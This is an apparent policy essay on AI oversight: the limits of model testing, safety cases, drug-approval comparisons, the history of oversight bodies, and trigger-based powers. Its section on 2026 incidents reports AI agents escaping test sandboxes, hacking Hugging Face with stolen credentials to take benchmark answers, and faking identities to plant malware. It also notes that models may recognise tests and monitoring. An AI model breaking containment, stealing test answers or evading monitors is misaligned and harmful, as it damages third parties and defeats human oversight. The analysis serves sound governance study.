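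METR reached a similar verdict on a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research so much that no one could manage it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests for this danger had become too easy for its models, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so whether a model has crossed a threshold becomes a matter of judgement.

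Expertise and access did not remove the uncertainty. METR had much closer access for its separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but still found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. An assessor with less time or skill would probably do worse, and might not realise how uncertain the result was.

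### Repeated tests, staged release and incident reports

Defenders of early assessment can reply that assessors could repeat their tests after each major update, which would catch changes like the apparent improvement in Mythos Preview. Running the tests is cheap. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 in model use at the typical price. Building new tests takes much longer. Zero Energy took five months to make, and two models beat it the first time AISI tested them. Repeated testing also does little to help when a model recognises every test.

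A staged release limits the harm from problems that the tests missed. If a developer expects a million uses a day but begins with 10,000, a failure rate of 0.1% will cause about 10 failures a day instead of 1,000. The developer can then fix the problem before expanding access. But the first users need to resemble later ones. Trusted security researchers may find technical flaws, but their use of the model will not show how criminals would use it. A staged release also helps little when even one failure would be unacceptable, or once the developer has published the model's weights.

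Incident reporting is the best way to find rare failures, because real use provides far more trials than any assessor can. But it works only if somebody notices the incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, so outside scrutiny helped even before METR had read them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other incident as serious. This is much stronger evidence than a few thousand tests before release could give, but it covers only one kind of failure. A search for internet access will not find a model that quietly gives bad advice, and Claude might overlook the same things when reviewing a transcript that it overlooked when acting.

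Safeguards also need monitoring, because a test of a safeguard is useful only as long as the safeguard is running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the company discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It can combine tests with other reasons for confidence, such as limits on what a model can access. Anthropic's eight claims come close to being a safety case. One is that the company can probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about, which may not cover misalignment its tests have missed.

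Cotra argues that companies generally do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. Anthropic's report is a partial exception, but several of its claims say only that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and no obvious test result would prove them wrong. It would be more useful to claim that monitoring catches at least 95% of the attacks that an outside team hides in the company's records. An assessor could check that figure and see when the monitoring got worse.

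A long argument can also seem stronger than it is. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the conclusion is only about 66% likely. Some of the claims in Anthropic's case describe backups in case others fail, so they don't all need to be true. But backups can share a weakness. For example, a model that recognised tests might also recognise monitoring. A reviewer therefore needs to check whether one mistake could defeat several parts of the argument.

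The main advantage of a safety case is that reviewers can say exactly which parts they disagree with. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of the model's limited capabilities, while questioning the rest of the argument. A regulator could then decide that a model needs a new review when its capabilities increase, even if nothing else has changed.

### The comparison with drug approval

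Supporters of stricter AI rules often point to medicines, as Baroness Chakrabarti did in the British parliament's inquiry. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the FDA's power comes from this control over access to the market. No equivalent approval requirement covers the whole AI industry.

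Drug trials also establish more than tests of AI models can. The pill tested in a trial is essentially the same as the one pharmacies later sell, and it can't detect that it is being tested, as an AI model might. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the drug or an alternative and compare the outcomes, so the trial measures the drug's effects on people. Most AI tests before release measure what a model can do in a simulation, and assessors have to infer from this how much harm it might cause in thousands of different uses.

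The 3/n rule applies to medicines too. Trials in which 3,000 people take a drug will more likely than not miss a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA had approved it, because a later trial found it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Because some dangers become clear only after approval, regulators continue to collect reports of harm after a drug goes on sale.

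Approval would be harder to apply to AI because it is unclear what counts as entering the market. The AI Now Institute points out that some companies build AI systems only for their own use, while others buy a model and adapt it. A rule that applied only to sales would miss a dangerous internal model. Drug regulation avoids part of this problem because American companies must submit their plans to the FDA before first testing a drug on people. A similar rule for AI could require a review before a company gives a powerful new model wide access to the company's systems.

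The FDA already regulates AI in medical devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025. Most had fixed algorithms that reviewers could assess, and none used generative AI, which produces text or images. The FDA's record is therefore encouraging for narrow tools but provides little evidence about frontier models.

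The device rules let a manufacturer submit a plan in advance for how it will change a device after approval, and this part of the rules could transfer more easily to AI. A developer could agree with its assessor that certain changes, such as giving a model internet access or letting it work unattended for days, would trigger new tests. Such a plan would cover changes the developer makes deliberately, but not an ability that nobody expected or one that users discover by combining the model with their own tools.

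## Whether bodies are founded before or after crises

The US FDA got its control over new medicines from laws Congress passed in 1938 and 1962, each after a drug had done serious harm. This history supports the common claim that serious oversight comes only after a disaster, because nothing else creates the political will. A rival claim is that bodies founded in calm times are better designed and already have experts in place when something goes wrong.

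### Focusing events and rushed laws

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden harm that pushes an issue up the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland describes such events as rare, and either harmful in themselves or a sign of greater harm to come. The public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. Birkland stresses that an event changes policy only if organised groups use it to press for change. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that reform needs a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same moment, and that the moment soon passes. If he is right, somebody has to write the proposal before the disaster.

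Legal scholars disagree about whether laws passed in a hurry after a crisis should be temporary. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 about five weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted accounting fraud. Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that legislators had hastily adopted old proposals for company boards, though research gave little reason to think they would work. She wanted emergency laws to expire unless legislators renewed them. John Coffee replied in 2012 that this would favour industry, because companies keep lobbying after the public has lost interest. Coffee's point seems especially relevant to AI, where a few very rich companies would lobby against renewal.

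### Drug law after two disasters

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law did not require safety tests, so the government could seize the medicine only because the name "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Legislators had been arguing about bills to replace that law since 1933. The deaths ended the deadlock and led them to add a requirement, passed in June 1938, that companies give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

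That review then limited the harm to Americans from the next disaster, thalidomide. The sedative caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, but few were American because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. She could do this only because the FDA already had the necessary power and staff.

Newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. By October, Congress had passed a bill that grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices, which began in 1959. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked and wait for the FDA's approval, whereas previously they could start selling if the agency did not object in time. The requirement to prove that a drug worked had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had more than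 halved the number of new drugs for little benefit, though other researchers attributed much of the fall to other causes.

The disasters gave the FDA its powers but didn't secure its independence. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees fund 65% of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and has to report to companies on how it uses them.

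### Fiscal councils before and after 2008

If crises lead to new oversight bodies, many fiscal councils should date from the years after the 2008 financial crisis. The table counts the first 42 of the 54 councils in Alonso and colleagues' alphabetical list by the year they began work.

| Began work | In today's EU | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 4 | 6 |
| 2008 | 0 | 1 |
| 2009–2012 | 3 | 2 |
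| 2013–2015 | 14 | 1 |
| 2016–2022 | 1 | 10 |

Thirty-one of the 42 councils began after 2008, but the timing differs sharply between the two groups. Most of the EU councils began within a three-year span, after the euro area's debt crisis led to new EU rules. Alonso and colleagues link Estonia's council to a requirement for euro countries, Greece's to a 2013 regulation and Germany's to the Fiscal Compact, a treaty on budget discipline. The crisis therefore led indirectly to many of these councils, including some in countries that had not needed a bailout.

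Governments outside the EU had more choice, and 10 of the 13 councils they founded after the 2008 crisis began at least eight years after it. Some of these countries had budget problems of their own, but the crisis is unlikely to explain a council founded in 2019. The number of councils was also rising before the crisis. Outside today's EU, six began between 1997 and 2007, about one every two years, compared with almost one a year from 2009 to 2022. Canada's budget office opened in 2008, but Canada had created the post of its head in 2006.

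These figures can't show which councils last longer, because the list leaves out any that closed before the end of 2024. It also dates Hungary's council from 2009, although parliament replaced its members and removed its staff. Costa Rica's council is on the list too. A 2019 law created it, but in May 2025 it was still not operating and had no staff or budget of its own.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

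Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to provide "early indications" of new technologies' benefits and harms. No disaster prompted it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains that legislators were tired of relying on the president's experts to judge the president's own programmes.

A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set the OTA's policies. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The founding act prohibited the OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. If Congress revived the OTA under the same law, as some have proposed, the office could hire outside AI testers but probably could not build its own testing centre like Britain's AISI.

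The OTA produced about 750 reports, papers and other documents. Its budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. The federal AI testing centre now gets $10 million.

Critics complained that the OTA duplicated other agencies' work and that its reports could take 18 months or more, sometimes arriving after Congress had voted. Republicans also accused it of bias, especially over its study of President Reagan's planned missile shield. In 1984 the conservative Heritage Foundation generally praised the office's quality controls but accused some staff of trying to discredit the shield. Rush Holt, a former congressman, defended the study years later, saying the office had simply concluded that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

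Early warning also fitted badly with what committees wanted, which was help with the bills in front of them. *Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopaedia entry, describes how the second director, Russell Peterson, drew up the office's own list of priorities, from space technology to productivity. This was closer to the founding idea.

The value of an early-warning office is also hard to see. Suppose the office costs $20 million a year, and each year there is a 5% chance of an event in which its advice saves $1 billion. Its advice is worth $50 million a year on average. But there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without such an event (0.95¹⁰), and in that case legislators will have spent $200 million without seeing any savings.

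Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut the cost of government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written as they prepared to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), notes that their objections closely resembled those critics had raised before the office existed. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that no other congressional agency had the scientific staff to do the OTA's work. Supporters proposed moving most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service and cutting the budget from $22 million to $15 million, but the proposal failed.

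Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget did not include the money.

### AI bodies founded on forecasts

Most of the public AI bodies date from 2023 and 2024. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes in November 2023. Ireland's advisory council and the EU's AI Office followed in early 2024, and governments agreed to create the UN panel that September. No AI system had yet caused a disaster, so the founders mostly relied on forecasts.

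AI oversight bodies had something like a focusing event in OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which was sudden and caught the attention of the public and politicians at the same time. The release did little immediate harm, but it made warnings about more powerful systems easier to believe.

Most of these bodies got no power over developers, as the first claim predicts. The EU is the exception. Without waiting for a disaster, it gave the Commission power to fine developers and restrict their models. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so legislators already had a text to amend when ChatGPT appeared, which broadly fits Kingdon's theory.

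### The agents that left their tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The company had been using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well several models could attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To see their full abilities, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters that block hacking in its products.

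The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software through an intermediary server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Using stolen login details and other previously unknown flaws, they ran code on its servers and took the answers from its database.

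Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, but did not know whose model was responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI said its own security team had also noticed unusual activity. OpenAI later found that the models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services.

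More disclosures followed quickly. At the end of July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). In early August, AISI and OpenAI disclosed further cases, including one agent that had faked identities to plant malicious software and another that had broken into a real website (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). The agents in AISI's evaluation ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

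Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in these incidents, so they matter mainly as a warning of worse ones. They also give the second claim some support. OpenAI's account cites AISI tests showing that models like Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complex attacks. AISI, which was founded before a crisis, therefore had relevant expertise but no power to make OpenAI contain its models better.

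### What governments did next

Several official measures appeared or were due to take effect after the July disclosures, but governments and legislators had begun some of them earlier.

| Measure | Date | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Yes, the draft is dated 13 July |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | Yes, under the 2024 act |
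| UN panel's brief on loss of control | 21 September 2026 | No, but the panel already existed |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September 2026 | No |
| EU requests for information and planned investigations | Autumn 2026 | No, but they use existing powers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes, signed December 2025 |

The legally binding rules in the table all predate the disclosures. ABC News links the accord directly to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, but the accord is voluntary. The UN panel could respond within about two months because its experts were already appointed, although it could only publish advice.

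The Kill Switch Act shows how an event can help an older proposal, even one that doesn't quite address it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the homeland security secretary ordered it. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the Hugging Face attack. But developers would have to report only certain events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happened outside structured testing. OpenAI's models were taking a structured test, so the reporting rule would probably not have covered the attack.

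Congress has not yet passed a binding federal law in response to the incidents. Five months is not long, but Congress passed a law only about eight months after the 1937 drug deaths and another three months after the thalidomide story. Those drugs, however, had killed or maimed people. The 2026 incidents suggest that a frightening near miss is not enough to get a law passed quickly. They don't show what Congress would do after an AI disaster that killed hundreds.

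### Timing against law, money and support

Earlier cases make it possible to compare timing with other explanations for a body's powers and survival.

| Body or power | Created after serious harm? | Can give binding orders? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's fiscal council | No | No | Survived a threat to its funding |
| Office of Technology Assessment | No | No | Lost its funding after 23 years |
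| EU AI Office | No | Yes | Gained its main powers over models in August 2026 |
| Hungary's first fiscal council | Yes | No | Lost its staff within two years |
| Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility | Yes | No | Still operating |
| FDA control over new drugs | Yes | Yes | Still in force |

Founding a body before or after a crisis does not predict its survival here, since each group includes one that lost its money or staff. Timing also doesn't determine which bodies get strong powers, because the EU established them before a crisis and the FDA gained them after one. Six well-known cases can't establish a general rule, but they show that serious powers can come without a disaster first.

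The founding instrument explains survival no better. The OTA was closed and Hungary's council was weakened even though both had statutes, while Sweden's council survived with only an ordinance. Funding explains more, because annual budgets gave opponents an easy way to act against the OTA and Hungary's council, although Sweden's council also depended on annual funding.

Political support fits the outcomes best. The OTA and the Hungarian council both faced a hostile new majority, whereas Sweden's government lacked a majority and needed to work with the opposition. Support at the founding seems to matter less than support when a body is attacked, since the Swedish opposition parties that later backed the council had originally voted against it. This explanation is partly circular, though, because once a body has survived, it is easy to conclude that it had enough support.

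A disaster may strengthen support for an oversight body by giving the public a reason to value it. This may have helped the FDA, but it did not save Hungary's council, even though the country had needed a financial rescue only two years earlier.

### Powers that grow on a trigger

A legislature could combine the two approaches by founding a small body early and deciding in advance what event would give it more power. Britain already does this on a small scale, since the Office for Budget Responsibility must assess planned measures if they are worth more than 1% of GDP.

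An AI law might begin by providing for 30 testers with a right to information and a duty to publish. Once a first trigger was met, they would gain the right to test every frontier model before release. If a model then failed a test specified in the law, a separate regulator could delay its release for 60 days. Legislators could debate these powers without the pressure of a crisis, and the testers could prepare to use them.

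A law triggered by ten deaths takes effect only after the harm it is supposed to prevent. A break-in by an AI agent would be an earlier trigger, but it works only if somebody detects and reports the break-in, and Anthropic took months to discover one of its own incidents. A capability test could work sooner. If the trigger had been a model completing AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, the testers would have gained their new right in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's disclosure.

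A capability trigger can also be set too high. The AI Now Institute criticised a rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order that applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold was just above the number used to train the largest model then in use, so the rule excluded every existing system. The institute also objected that a model's danger depends on how people use it, which computing power does not measure.

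The people who decide whether the trigger for new powers has occurred may have something to gain from the decision. Testers would get more power by saying yes, while a minister who wanted to attract AI companies might prefer to say no. The law could reduce both problems by specifying a public test and having a second laboratory repeat it. The new powers should then start automatically unless legislators vote to stop them. Otherwise they might go unused, like British ministers' power to make AI safety rules under the Crime and Policing Act.

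An oversight body needs money and staff by the time it gets new powers. Good tests can take months to build, so a body that started hiring only after its new powers were triggered would be unable to use them for some time. Compulsory fees from developers could pay for the expansion without a new vote on the body's budget.

The added powers could be given an expiry date, an idea of Romano's, after five years for example, but Coffee's objection would still hold. Developers would have strong reason to lobby against renewal if those years had passed without a crisis. It would be harder to exploit a compulsory public review that left the powers in place unless legislators voted to remove them.

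Legislators can change their minds before even a well-designed trigger takes effect. EU legislators postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems only weeks before the start date.
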